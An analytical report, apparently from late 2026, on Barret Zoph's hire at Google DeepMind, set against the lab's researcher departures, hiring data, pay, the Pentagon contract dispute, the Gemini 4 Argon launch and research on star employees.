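Nolan's engineers are also limited as witnesses. According to Cai, most staff learned of the change as it became public, so engineers can describe the reporting lines and the mood in the office much better than Pichai's motives. The laboratory's independence was already contentious. Some London employees had launched a union drive in May, after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Google's spokespeople had to reassure staff as well as investors, who had just seen Alphabet's shares fall 4% in a day.

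Google denied that the two exits were connected, and the reporting contains no direct evidence against that. Hassabis's long withdrawal suggests that his move didn't depend on Dean's, and Dean's stated reason for leaving has nothing to do with Hassabis. Alphabet didn't explain the shared date to Reuters, but it may have wanted to get the bad news out in one day. Even if the exits had separate causes, together they meant that Kavukcuoglu took full charge just as Gemini lost the last two of the three technical leaders who had been running its development.

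### Where Zoph's job fits

Google said Zoph is on the Gemini team, according to IT之家, and Pichai wrote in his memo that Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development. Zoph therefore works in Kavukcuoglu's organization, and would even if his post formally belonged to research, which Kavukcuoglu also oversees. His exact place in that organization can only be inferred.

A vice president at Google normally ranks one step below a senior vice president, so Zoph could report directly to Kavukcuoglu. He could also report to another vice president who leads all of Gemini, since people at large companies sometimes manage others of the same rank. The August departures make a direct reporting line somewhat more likely than in the spring, when Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer stood between Kavukcuoglu and much of the technical work. Google hasn't published a new organization chart.

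Zoph probably takes over part of what the departed leaders did, without being the successor to any one of them. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* describes Vinyals as a vice president of research and technical lead on Gemini. Zoph received the same vice president title three weeks after Vinyals left, but Vinyals had helped lead the whole model, whereas Google mentioned only reinforcement learning and post-training for Zoph. Three weeks is also a short time to recruit someone this senior from scratch, so talks with Zoph may well have started before Vinyals's exit was public.

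Zoph's field matches the weakness Google admitted to, since laboratories rely heavily on reinforcement learning for coding and agents. Reports of the failed attempt in June mention only new training data, and don't specify whether the problem was in pre-training, post-training or both. If it was mainly in pre-training, Zoph's team would have inherited a problem it could only partly fix.

Zoph will also depend on Kavukcuoglu for computing power. Long coding tasks use many tokens per attempt, so a serious reinforcement learning run needs chips that the cloud business and the pre-training teams also want. Kavukcuoglu's authority over the laboratory and good relations with the cloud business could matter as much to Zoph's work as the wording of his title.

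## Researchers leaving and joining Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind had been losing well-known researchers all year when Zoph joined. Jeff Dean's exit in August drew the most attention, but several others had already left, some for direct competitors.

| Person | Work at Google DeepMind | Exit | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Silver | Reinforcement learning, including AlphaGo | By January 2026 | Ineffable Intelligence, his own company |
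| Noam Shazeer | Vice president of engineering; co-lead of Gemini | Announced 17 June | OpenAI |
| John Jumper | Vice president and engineering fellow; AlphaFold | Announced 19 June | Anthropic |
| Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel | AlphaFold | Soon after Jumper | Anthropic |

Silver had spent nearly 13 years at DeepMind and led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that he became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up, in January, after officially leaving DeepMind. A friend had registered the company the previous November. In April it raised Europe's largest seed round, $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. Its stated goal is to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, one of the two fields Google hired Zoph for.

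By September Ineffable had taken on six more "cofounders", including four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led RL on AlphaStar, which mastered the game StarCraft II, and later used AI to discover new RL algorithms. Kahn treats these hires as part of the wave of departures from DeepMind, but at least one of the four, Wojciech Czarnecki, had left earlier. Eleven days before, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) had listed him as chief technology officer of another company, Fundamental. Ineffable also has a partnership with Google Cloud for computing power, so Google is a supplier to both Ineffable and Dean's start-up.

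Shazeer and Jumper went directly to competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. Shazeer helped invent the transformer in 2017 and later left Google to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him back with a team of his researchers, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026), and he stayed less than two years. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. According to Singh (2026), in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, he was leaving after nearly nine years, and Hassabis replied to his post by praising what they had achieved together.

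Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% on the following Monday. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, blames the two exits, though the cause of a one-day fall is hard to know.

### Arrivals

Google DeepMind was hiring as well. Rafael Rafailov came from Thinking Machines Lab, Zoph's former company, to work on scaling up RL for Gemini. Rafailov is best known for direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains a model on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the ideal trained model under a drift penalty, π* ∝ π₀ × exp(r/β), and solves it for the reward:

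r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

The constant cancels when training compares two answers to the same prompt, so the model's own probabilities can replace the reward model's scores. Rafailov's and Zoph's jobs clearly overlap, but it is not public whether one works for the other.

In May the laboratory recruited a group of researchers from Contextual AI, including Douwe Kiela, the start-up's co-founder and chief executive. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that Google would pay roughly $100 million to license the start-up's technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers. That would be less than $5 million per researcher, even if the whole payment were counted as a hiring cost. Google brought back Shazeer through the same kind of deal, at 27 times the total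 price.

The Next Web described frontier laboratories as largely staffed by "the same few hundred people passing between them", with every hire visibly somebody else's loss. Zoph is an odd example, since he had left OpenAI ten weeks before he announced his move. The description may be roughly right for people who have trained a leading model from start to finish. But laboratories also employ many researchers and engineers whose moves never make the news, and the best available data is about them.

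### Zeki Data's analysis

The day after Zoph's announcement, Nolan published findings from Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists, and "members of technical staff", a common job title at AI labs. It left out managers, executives, interns, and people in customer-facing or nontechnical jobs.

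Its main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people a laboratory hires for each one who leaves:

| Laboratory | Period | Arrivals for each departure | Average annual growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | about 12 | – |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | about 2 | 27% |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 | – |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 | 97% |
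| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 | 152% |

A laboratory that hires two researchers for every one who leaves is still growing, and it shrinks only if the ratio falls below 1 to 1. If it has 1,000 researchers, loses 100 in a year and hires 200, it ends the year with 1,100. At 12 to 1, it would have hired 1,200 and ended with 2,100.

A laboratory that hires exactly two people for each one who leaves grows by as many people as it loses. At that ratio, if Google DeepMind were still growing at its average rate of 27% a year, it would be losing more than a quarter of these staff every year. That is hard to believe, so its growth has probably fallen well below the average.

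Some of the fall in the ratio could have come from the laboratory's growth alone. Suppose a laboratory hires 600 people every year and 5% of its staff leave. With 1,000 staff, it loses 50 a year, a ratio of 12 hires to 1 departure. With 2,000 staff, it loses 100 a year and the ratio falls to 6 to 1, although nobody has become more likely to leave. At that size, a ratio of 2 to 1 would require fewer hires, a higher rate of leaving, or both.

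The starting ratio of 12 to 1 may also be too high, because Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023, at the start of that quarter. If Brain researchers changed the employer on their public profiles that spring and Zeki counted them as new hires, it would have greatly overstated arrivals. The latest figure may be too low, because Zeki compiled its data in August, partway through the quarter, and people can be slow to update their profiles after changing jobs.

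The comparison with other companies uses part of one quarter of 2026 for Google DeepMind but all of 2025 for its competitors. Meta's lead of 3 to 2 could easily disappear if both figures covered the same months, though Anthropic's is too large for that. But Anthropic and OpenAI started much smaller, which makes high growth rates easier. For example, a laboratory of 100 people that grows by 152% adds 152 people, while one of 1,000 that grows by 27% adds 270.

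Zeki's method leaves out managers and executives, so it may not count Zoph, a vice president, as an arrival, or Shazeer and Jumper as departures. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of whether Google is gaining or losing the most senior people, and the famous departures are evidence about a group that only partly overlaps with the one Zeki counted.

### Regions, destinations and specialties

In 2022–23 Google DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki found no sharper fall for a major AI laboratory in any region. This does not necessarily mean that Google DeepMind hired fewer people. If total hires in the region had risen from 1,000 to 3,000, for example, its own would have risen from 490 to 558. The figures do show that researchers in London or Paris now have many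 more employers to choose from. Zeki named Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI as the main gainers in the region, and Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, also pointed to Microsoft and Meta.

Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Hurd said more research-minded staff than usual were starting companies and bringing friends with them, which fits what Silver did.

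Nolan also reports a "net loss" of expertise in language models and systems that handle images and sound, which are Gemini's core technology. Specialists in these areas made up 19.2% of the people who left during the year and 15.6% of those who joined. But at a ratio of two people joining for each one leaving, the laboratory gained about 31 such specialists and lost about 19 for every 100 departures. Their number would have fallen only if the year's overall ratio had been below about 1.2 to 1. Computer vision specialists also made up a smaller share of those who joined than of those who left, while the reverse was true for robotics and machine learning for science.

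Google DeepMind's gain in science contrasts with its losses from AlphaFold. By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left since it came out in 2021, or about 11% of the remaining authors each year. That rate wouldn't be remarkable for an ordinary engineering team, but it matters more for a small group whose work led to a Nobel Prize, especially when Jumper, Adler and Pritzel all chose the same competitor. The Financial Times reported in July that the laboratory had reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year, some to Gemini and others to subjects such as genomics and nuclear fusion.

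Google DeepMind did not respond to Nolan's request for comment on Zeki's findings.

### Pay and shares

The staff who spoke to Nolan attributed the departures to a combination of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of their expected stock-market listings, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, and low morale. Three of the five still worked at the laboratory and were explaining why others had left, so they may have known more about the offers than about what their colleagues thought of them.

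Google responded by offering its staff more money. An engineer told Nolan earlier in August that some staff had received large retention and equity bonuses, after a previous round of extra pay when Meta was bidding aggressively for researchers. Kahn describes a special class of stock options that vest faster, giving employees the right to them sooner. A Google spokesperson said of the departures in general that people regularly move between technology companies and that Google was focused on attracting those who share DeepMind's mission.

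Neither Shazeer nor Jumper had publicly explained his decision when Kahn wrote about them in June. Kahn doubted that either had left for money, because Shazeer had probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.AI deal and Jumper, whom Kahn had interviewed many times, didn't seem driven by it. If Jumper left because Anthropic offered better science, Kahn argued, that was much worse news for Google. His doubt about money is reasonable for two people who were already rich, but it doesn't apply to most of the researchers in Zeki's data, for whom shares granted before a company goes public could be the largest sum they ever earn.

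A listing changes that calculation. Suppose a researcher receives $10 million in shares when investors value a private laboratory at $500 billion, and the laboratory later lists at $1.5 trillion. Ignoring dilution, the grant is worth $30 million at the listing. A researcher who receives $10 million in shares at the listing price needs the company to reach $4.5 trillion for the same gain. The shares can still rise, but someone who joins after the listing has missed any jump that came with it. They can also compare the offer fairly directly with Google's, because both stocks are publicly traded.

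A listing brings employees who joined earlier closer to being able to sell their shares. Newly listed companies usually impose a lock-up, a period in which employees and early investors may not sell. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* relayed a report in August that Anthropic was considering a lock-up longer than the customary 180 days, and might also let existing shareholders sell some shares in the offering itself. Once a lock-up ended, former Google researchers at Anthropic would have less financial reason to stay, and Google might be able to win some of them back more easily.

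Zoph went against this trend. He left OpenAI before its expected listing and then joined Google, which had been publicly traded for two decades. He may have kept some OpenAI shares, and his pay at Google is private, so his move doesn't show that money was unimportant to him.

### Publication rules, products and workload

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of research papers and could hold back strategically sensitive work on generative AI for six months. Researchers found it harder to publish studies that exposed weaknesses in products or gave away valuable techniques. The laboratory said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to research elsewhere.

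Hurd told Nolan that the decline in Google DeepMind's position coincided with these rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of its main attractions. Papers make a researcher's work visible to other employers and to universities, so an embargo hurts researchers personally. But the rules were probably not the main reason people left, because the most common destinations, Anthropic and OpenAI, also keep most details of how they train their leading models secret. Someone whose chief complaint was secrecy would gain little by moving to the equivalent job there. The rules better explain why some people left to found companies or return to universities.

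The turn towards products is a related but broader complaint. A former engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." The reassignment of the researchers who developed AlphaFold fits this account. Jumper's choice may fit it too, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently said the company would do more in biology.

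Shazeer first left Google for the opposite reason: it was slow to turn LaMDA, an early chatbot he had helped build, into a product. Current and former employees told Kahn that Google was still bureaucratic and risk-averse. Alphabet's defenders say that a profitable public company with billions of users can't take the same risks as a start-up. If Shazeer left for the same reason in 2026, which he hasn't said, then Google was losing some people for being too commercial and others for not being commercial enough. Kavukcuoglu's focus on Gemini might satisfy people like Shazeer but drive away more of the scientists.

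Zoph's job is in the part of the laboratory that gains from this change, which gives Gemini priority. Someone who wants to work on post-training for a product with a huge number of users has little reason to object to it.

Being behind also made the work harder. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time under pressure to catch up, and said people burn out when every week is an emergency. Employees also described Hassabis as absent, in contrast to Sergey Brin. Google replied that AI is intensely competitive, that several researchers had publicly expressed excitement about their work, and that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. Burnout is a better reason for quitting than for joining Anthropic or OpenAI, which are in the same race. But it could still persuade someone who already had an offer to accept it, because long hours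 are easier to bear at a laboratory that seems to be winning.

### The Pentagon contract

Some people resigned over an agreement between Google and the US Defense Department. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed it on 27 April. A Google spokesperson described it as an amendment to an existing contract.

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the disputed terms let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement also states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts said this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organization LawAI, read the contract as also requiring Google to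 remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants. Doing so could well mean changing how a model behaves after post-training, though Google has not linked Zoph's work to the contract.

Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and one researcher later put the number at around a thousand. In a memo to staff, Google said it "proudly" works with the military and would continue to. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, so Google had reason to think it would be penalized for refusing.

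Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left in June, gives the fullest account of a resignation. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes his months of trying to prevent the deal. He reasoned that Google would not care much if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, so he first looked for the few people it could not do without. "Perhaps I just needed to coordinate 10", he wrote, and he soon narrowed this to one, Jeff Dean, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

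Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean and wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language, a review body and a yearly transparency report. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic and met Turner for lunch, but did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred it to two senior policy staff. According to Turner, they never gave him an assessment, and Google signed a few weeks later.

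Hassabis defended Google's position, saying it needed to work with democratic governments and that its AI principles had not changed. In February 2025 Google had removed an explicit promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Turner objected that the new test, whether benefits substantially outweigh harms, is hard to apply when Google can't see what the military does with Gemini. Turner also credited Google with dropping a bid for a drone contract after an ethics review. This is one participant's account, and the people Turner criticizes may remember the events differently.

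The OECD's AI incident monitor listed Turner's resignation in mid-July under the title *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). In August, Axios reported that multiple Google employees had publicly said they resigned over the deal. Not all of them worked at DeepMind. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* covers René Mayrhofer, a security director elsewhere at Google. He is a pacifist and objected to working for militaries that wage offensive war.

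The contract probably accounts for only a small part of the departures. Google signed it in April 2026, long after Silver had left and well into the 12 months covered by Zeki's figures on where leavers went. OpenAI had accepted similar terms, so the 14% of leavers who went there were presumably not trying to avoid military work. Some of the 25% who chose Anthropic may have been. The contract may also have deterred potential applicants, who aren't counted in figures on departures.

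Dean left Google in August. In a note added to the essay, Turner praised him for leaving but acknowledged that no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon. The contract was more than three months old when Dean left, and he had given other reasons for going.

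## Gemini 4 and what one senior hire can change

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its first flagship model since Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, five weeks after Zoph announced his move. Google had hired Zoph for post-training, and Gemini 4 was in post-training that September, so he may have worked on it, but he had time to make only a small contribution.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Zoph's announcement |
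|---|---|---|
| Late July | Pichai says that Google is training Gemini 4 | about −30 |
| 26 August | Zoph announces his move | 0 |
| 23 September | Kavukcuoglu says that Gemini 4 is in early post-training | 28 |
| 30 September | Google announces Argon and gives it to a few cybersecurity partners | 35 |
| 13 October | Google releases Argon to developers and subscribers | 48 |
| 18 November | Google releases the fourth Gemini 4 model | 84 |

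Google had made the most expensive decisions about Gemini 4 by the summer. 9to5Google (2026) quoted Sundar Pichai as saying in July that the next frontier would need "much larger base models" and that Google was putting a lot of its computing power into Gemini 4. Pre-training produces the base model, so Google had settled its size and architecture, and probably most of its data, about a month before Zoph's announcement.

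At a conference on 23 September, Koray Kavukcuoglu said that Gemini 4 had entered early post-training and that he hoped to release it well before the end of the year, according to IT之家's *谷歌确认新一代旗舰模型Gemini 4即将推出，有望不用等到年底* (2026). He wanted to release the first post-training results as soon as possible, because they looked good, and then improve the model quickly. Golberg (2026), in *Gemini 4 arrive bien plus tôt que prévu*, noted that Google still gave no exact date or performance figures. The announcement came a week later.

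Kavukcuoglu probably used "early" to mean that most of the post-training he planned was still to come. Post-training can't have only just begun, because Google's engineers were already using Gemini 4 to run Antigravity, the company's programming tool, and a raw pre-trained model would be of little use for that. Tulsee Doshi, the head of Gemini products at Google DeepMind, told Axios on 30 September that staff had been testing the model "in recent weeks".

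Zoph's start date is not public. If he began in the first half of September, he had two to four weeks before Google announced Argon and another two weeks before the wider release. In that time, an experienced manager could notice that a reward was encouraging the wrong behavior, argue for dropping some of the training tasks, or help decide which checkpoint was good enough to release. He could hardly have recruited a team, had them build new reinforcement learning environments, trained a large model in those environments, and tested it for safety. He was also new to the code and to most of his colleagues.

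Accounts of the launch don't link Zoph to Gemini 4. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) doesn't mention him, and Google later attributed its progress to computing power, organization and help from AI.

Zoph's influence is more likely to show in later models, since Kavukcuoglu planned to keep improving Gemini 4 after its first release. By the time the fourth Gemini 4 model came out, Zoph could have been at work for more than two months. Even then, his contribution would be hard to isolate, because Rafael Rafailov and many less famous people were also working on RL for Gemini. A customer who finds that the new model writes better code can't tell whose work improved it.

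### What became of Gemini 3.5 Pro

Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship Google had promised for June, never came out. Kavukcuoglu said at the September conference that after Gemini 3 and 3.1 the company had taken a small step back and concentrated on its Flash models, because learning as fast as possible mattered most at that point. He said the priority was now Gemini 4, but didn't say whether Google had formally canceled 3.5 Pro.

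This explanation makes sense, since a small model costs less to train and a laboratory can therefore test more ideas with the same chips, then apply the best ones to the next large model. But it makes the change sound more deliberate than it probably was. 3.5 Pro had trouble with coding over the summer, and the company may have decided to learn from smaller models because the large one wasn't good enough. Mills also cites a July Axios report that poor morale contributed to the delay.

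How much of 3.5 Pro carried over to Gemini 4 is unclear. Pichai's remarks about a much larger base model suggest that Google didn't simply rename 3.5 Pro, but it could still have reused the data, training tasks and evaluations.

### Argon's results

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented the model as one for real-world coding, office work in large companies and cyber defense. *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026) adds that Google also trained it for creative writing. Google had admitted to being behind in coding.

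Google said that Argon led on certain coding and office-work benchmarks and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, judged from Google's table of results that the model wasn't "running circles around the competition" but had an edge in many areas. The clearest win was on a benchmark of long legal assignments from the legal AI company Harvey. The gains in coding were steadier and smaller.

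At the wider release, Google reported that Argon was first on the Vals Index, an outside ranking that combines tests in finance, coding, law and tax. The index covers the kinds of work that Google had emphasized, so ranking first doesn't establish that Argon was the best model in general. But it makes it implausible that Google's own table was merely a selection of flattering results.

*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a summary of Google's post from 13 October, also gives results from inside the company. Engineers who used Argon in Antigravity submitted over 35% more code written with agents, and nearly a third less of it had to be rolled back. The Chrome team used the model to separate the browser's basic handling of web pages from an old folder of about 6 million lines, and finished months of work in weeks. Argon also made xTB, a quantum chemistry package, 2.3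 times as fast. The chemistry result is the easiest to interpret, because anyone can time a program before and after a change. The code submission figures are harder to interpret, because the engineers who took up the model first may have differed from their colleagues, and submitting more code doesn't always mean getting more useful work done.

Mills cites a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that some Google employees had found the model lacking in internal tests. Google told Bloomberg that this was inaccurate. Both accounts could have some basis, since thousands of people were trying the model on different problems, and a model can do very well on benchmarks but still annoy the people who work with it.

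Subscribers to Google's AI Pro and AI Ultra plans could use Argon in the Gemini app from 13 October. Developers paid $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Google said both prices would double after 30 November. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that vetted security specialists could get a version without the usual restrictions on cyber tasks.

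Argon came much earlier than some well-informed outsiders expected. In August, the forecasting company FutureSearch had predicted that Gemini 4 would become generally available in June 2027, with an 80% chance of a date between March 2027 and February 2028. Argon came out five months before that range began. Kan and colleagues had been even more pessimistic, writing on the day of the leadership change that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its odds of regaining the lead had "dropped to zero". They cited departures from its RL teams and poor allocation of computing power.

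Google was already training Gemini 4 when both August forecasts appeared. The October release exceeded them mostly because the forecasters had underestimated work that was under way. It would have looked just as surprising if Google had not hired Zoph or anyone else that month.

### Google's explanations for its progress

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the laboratory's internal index of model capability had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, and Google credited this to more computing power and organizational investment.

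The second account came from Kavukcuoglu in a Financial Times interview on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that the AI helps researchers to design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Zoph worked on using AI to design architectures in 2016, though he used a small controller network and Google now uses general-purpose models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own, and he said that Google would keep people in charge of it.

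The two accounts are in some tension, but both can be true, because a laboratory can hand a lot of work to AI without moving much faster overall. Suppose that developing a model takes 100 days, with 30 spent writing code and the rest spent running experiments, waiting for training to finish and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, those 30 days become 10 and the whole project takes 80, which is only a fifth less even though AI now does most of the coding. If the next model is also harder to build, even that saving may disappear, leaving the laboratory's rate of progress unchanged.

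Google's figures for its own code are consistent with this. According to The News International, the share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters or more of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

The accounts also concern slightly different periods and outcomes. The safety report could only cover work up to about September, while Kavukcuoglu was talking in late November about recent gains and a faster release schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) in 36 days. A faster schedule is weak evidence of faster research, because models of one generation usually share much of their data and training methods, and the later ones therefore take less work than the first.

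Google's incentives also differed between the two occasions. A safety report that found a large acceleration would have raised questions about whether the company's safeguards were sufficient. An executive talking to a financial newspaper has reason to make the results sound dramatic when the company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure that year. The October account is more useful because it includes a measurement and specifies what was measured, while "a major factor" could mean almost anything from a tenth of the improvement to most of it.

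On either account, a single recruit could have made little difference. "Organizational investment" is broad enough to include hiring, and perhaps Kavukcuoglu's new authority over the laboratory, but a vice president who arrived a few weeks before the launch could have been only a very small part of it.

### Studies of star employees

Researchers in other fields have studied enough cases of organizations gaining or losing a star to separate the star's effect from other factors. Three of these studies are particularly relevant to Zoph's move.

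*Can They Take It With Them?* (Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda, 2008) examines whether star performers stay stars when they change employers, using stock analysts at American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. The magazine Institutional Investor ranks such analysts every year by polling the fund managers who use their research, so each analyst's standing can be compared before and after a move using an outside measure. Stars who changed banks did worse than stars who stayed, both immediately and for at least five years.

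The results varied widely with the type of move. Performance fell most among analysts who moved to a less capable bank or moved alone. Analysts who moved between equally capable banks did worse for about two years. Those who moved to a stronger bank, or took teammates with them, showed no significant decline. The likely reason is that much of what looked like individual talent depended on colleagues, internal data and a familiar way of working.

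*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), a related article by Groysberg, Nanda and Nitin Nohria, covers 1,052 star analysts at 78 banks over the same period. Of those who moved, 46% did poorly in the following year, and performance fell by about 20% on average. More than a third of the hired stars left their new bank within three years.

Zoph's case has features from both ends of this range. Google has more computing power than almost anyone, so he should count as having moved to a capable employer, and he had worked there for six years. But he had been away for four years, a long time in this field, and three of his most senior former coauthors had just left. Nobody has reported that he brought a team. His previous two jobs lasted fifteen months and five months, so the figure on early departures is also relevant, although he has returned to research, where he stayed longest.

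The study has limits as a guide to AI laboratories. Analysts write reports under their own names, and clients vote on them. A vice president of research works mostly through other people, and there is no published yearly ranking of post-training managers. The study can't show whether a manager would take longer than an analyst to learn a new organization, or would be better at carrying over what matters, judgment about what to try.

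*Why Stars Matter* (Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, 2014) uses publication records from 1980 to 2008 to compare university departments of evolutionary biology before and after they hired a star. A department's output, weighted by citations, rose by about 54% on average, and by 48% when the star's own papers were excluded.

Surprisingly, most of the remaining gain came from the better people the department hired afterwards. The scientists already there did no better on average, since those who worked on subjects close to the star's became more productive but the rest became less so. The improvement in hiring was strongest at middle-ranked universities, presumably because a top department attracts good applicants anyway.

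This suggests looking at who joins Google DeepMind after Zoph as well as at what he does. The laboratory had fallen behind its competitors and lost several famous people by August, so it may have had more to gain from a respected name than a year earlier. An RL researcher choosing between offers might well care that Zoph is there. But Google was also raising its researchers' pay, and Argon's results presumably made the laboratory more attractive, so a wave of good recruits in the winter would have several possible causes. The university study has a milder version of this problem, since a department that has just received money may hire a star and several other good people in the same few years.

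The 48% doesn't carry over to a large laboratory. A university department may have a few dozen scientists, and one new professor can influence the hiring of many of them. If Zoph made 30 close colleagues 48% more productive, which is a generous assumption, a laboratory with 3,000 researchers and engineers would gain the equivalent of about 14 people, or half of one percent of its staff. The gain would matter more if those 30 people were working on the laboratory's main bottleneck, but it still wouldn't resemble the effect on a department.

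In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang tracked more than 5,000 coauthors of 112 leading life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. A sudden death has nothing to do with a university's budget or plans, so a later drop in the coauthors' work probably resulted from the loss. Their output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover.

The loss fell mainly on coauthors who worked on similar subjects to the star, and distance made little difference. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that these coauthors had lost a source of ideas. If the same is true of AI research, Zoph's influence should reach people who work on RL and post-training in London as well as in California, but barely affect the rest of the laboratory.

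A decline of 5% to 8% is modest for the loss of a scientific superstar, which is a reason not to expect too much from one arrival. The figure probably applies better to the people Google lost than to the one it gained. Even for them the comparison is imperfect, because Noam Shazeer and John Jumper took what they knew to OpenAI and Anthropic, and a study of deaths can't measure the effect of that. Coauthors at universities can also choose their own subjects, whereas a company can immediately give a departed leader's project to someone else.

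*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) later examined 452 such deaths and found that a star's absence also has benefits. After a star died, collaborators published less in the star's field, but outsiders published more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Prominent scientists can apparently discourage newcomers without meaning to. Google DeepMind lost all three of Gemini's technical leaders in the summer of 2026, so younger researchers there may have found it easier to get an idea adopted that autumn, whether or not Zoph had joined.

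The evidence from AI laboratories is less systematic. Zeki Data counted the people who moved between laboratories but did not track how their teams did afterwards. Thinking Machines Lab offers one informal test, since it released the much-improved Inkling 2 Small within ten months of losing Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. The model might have been better if they had stayed.

### Why one person might matter more in AI

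These studies may understate what Zoph could do. A professor's influence on colleagues is mostly informal, whereas a vice president can decide what other people work on and which experiments get the chips. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for ten large RL experiments in a quarter, and two of them are useful. A manager who chooses well enough to get three useful ones raises the program's output by half. Whether Zoph has that much authority depends on the size of his team, which Google hasn't disclosed.

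The use of AI in research could make this kind of judgment more valuable. Axios observed in June that companies were placing extraordinary value on a tiny number of people who know how to direct AI research, even as they raced to automate more of it. If agents can run in a day an experiment that used to take an engineer two weeks, a good idea produces results sooner and a laboratory can try more ideas. Choosing which ones to try then becomes a larger share of the work left for people.

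But this advantage lasts only as long as people are clearly better than AI agents at choosing experiments. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power Google uses to develop the next generations of Gemini. If those agents learn to choose experiments and not just run them, they will take over the part of the job that a laboratory would hire someone like Zoph to do.
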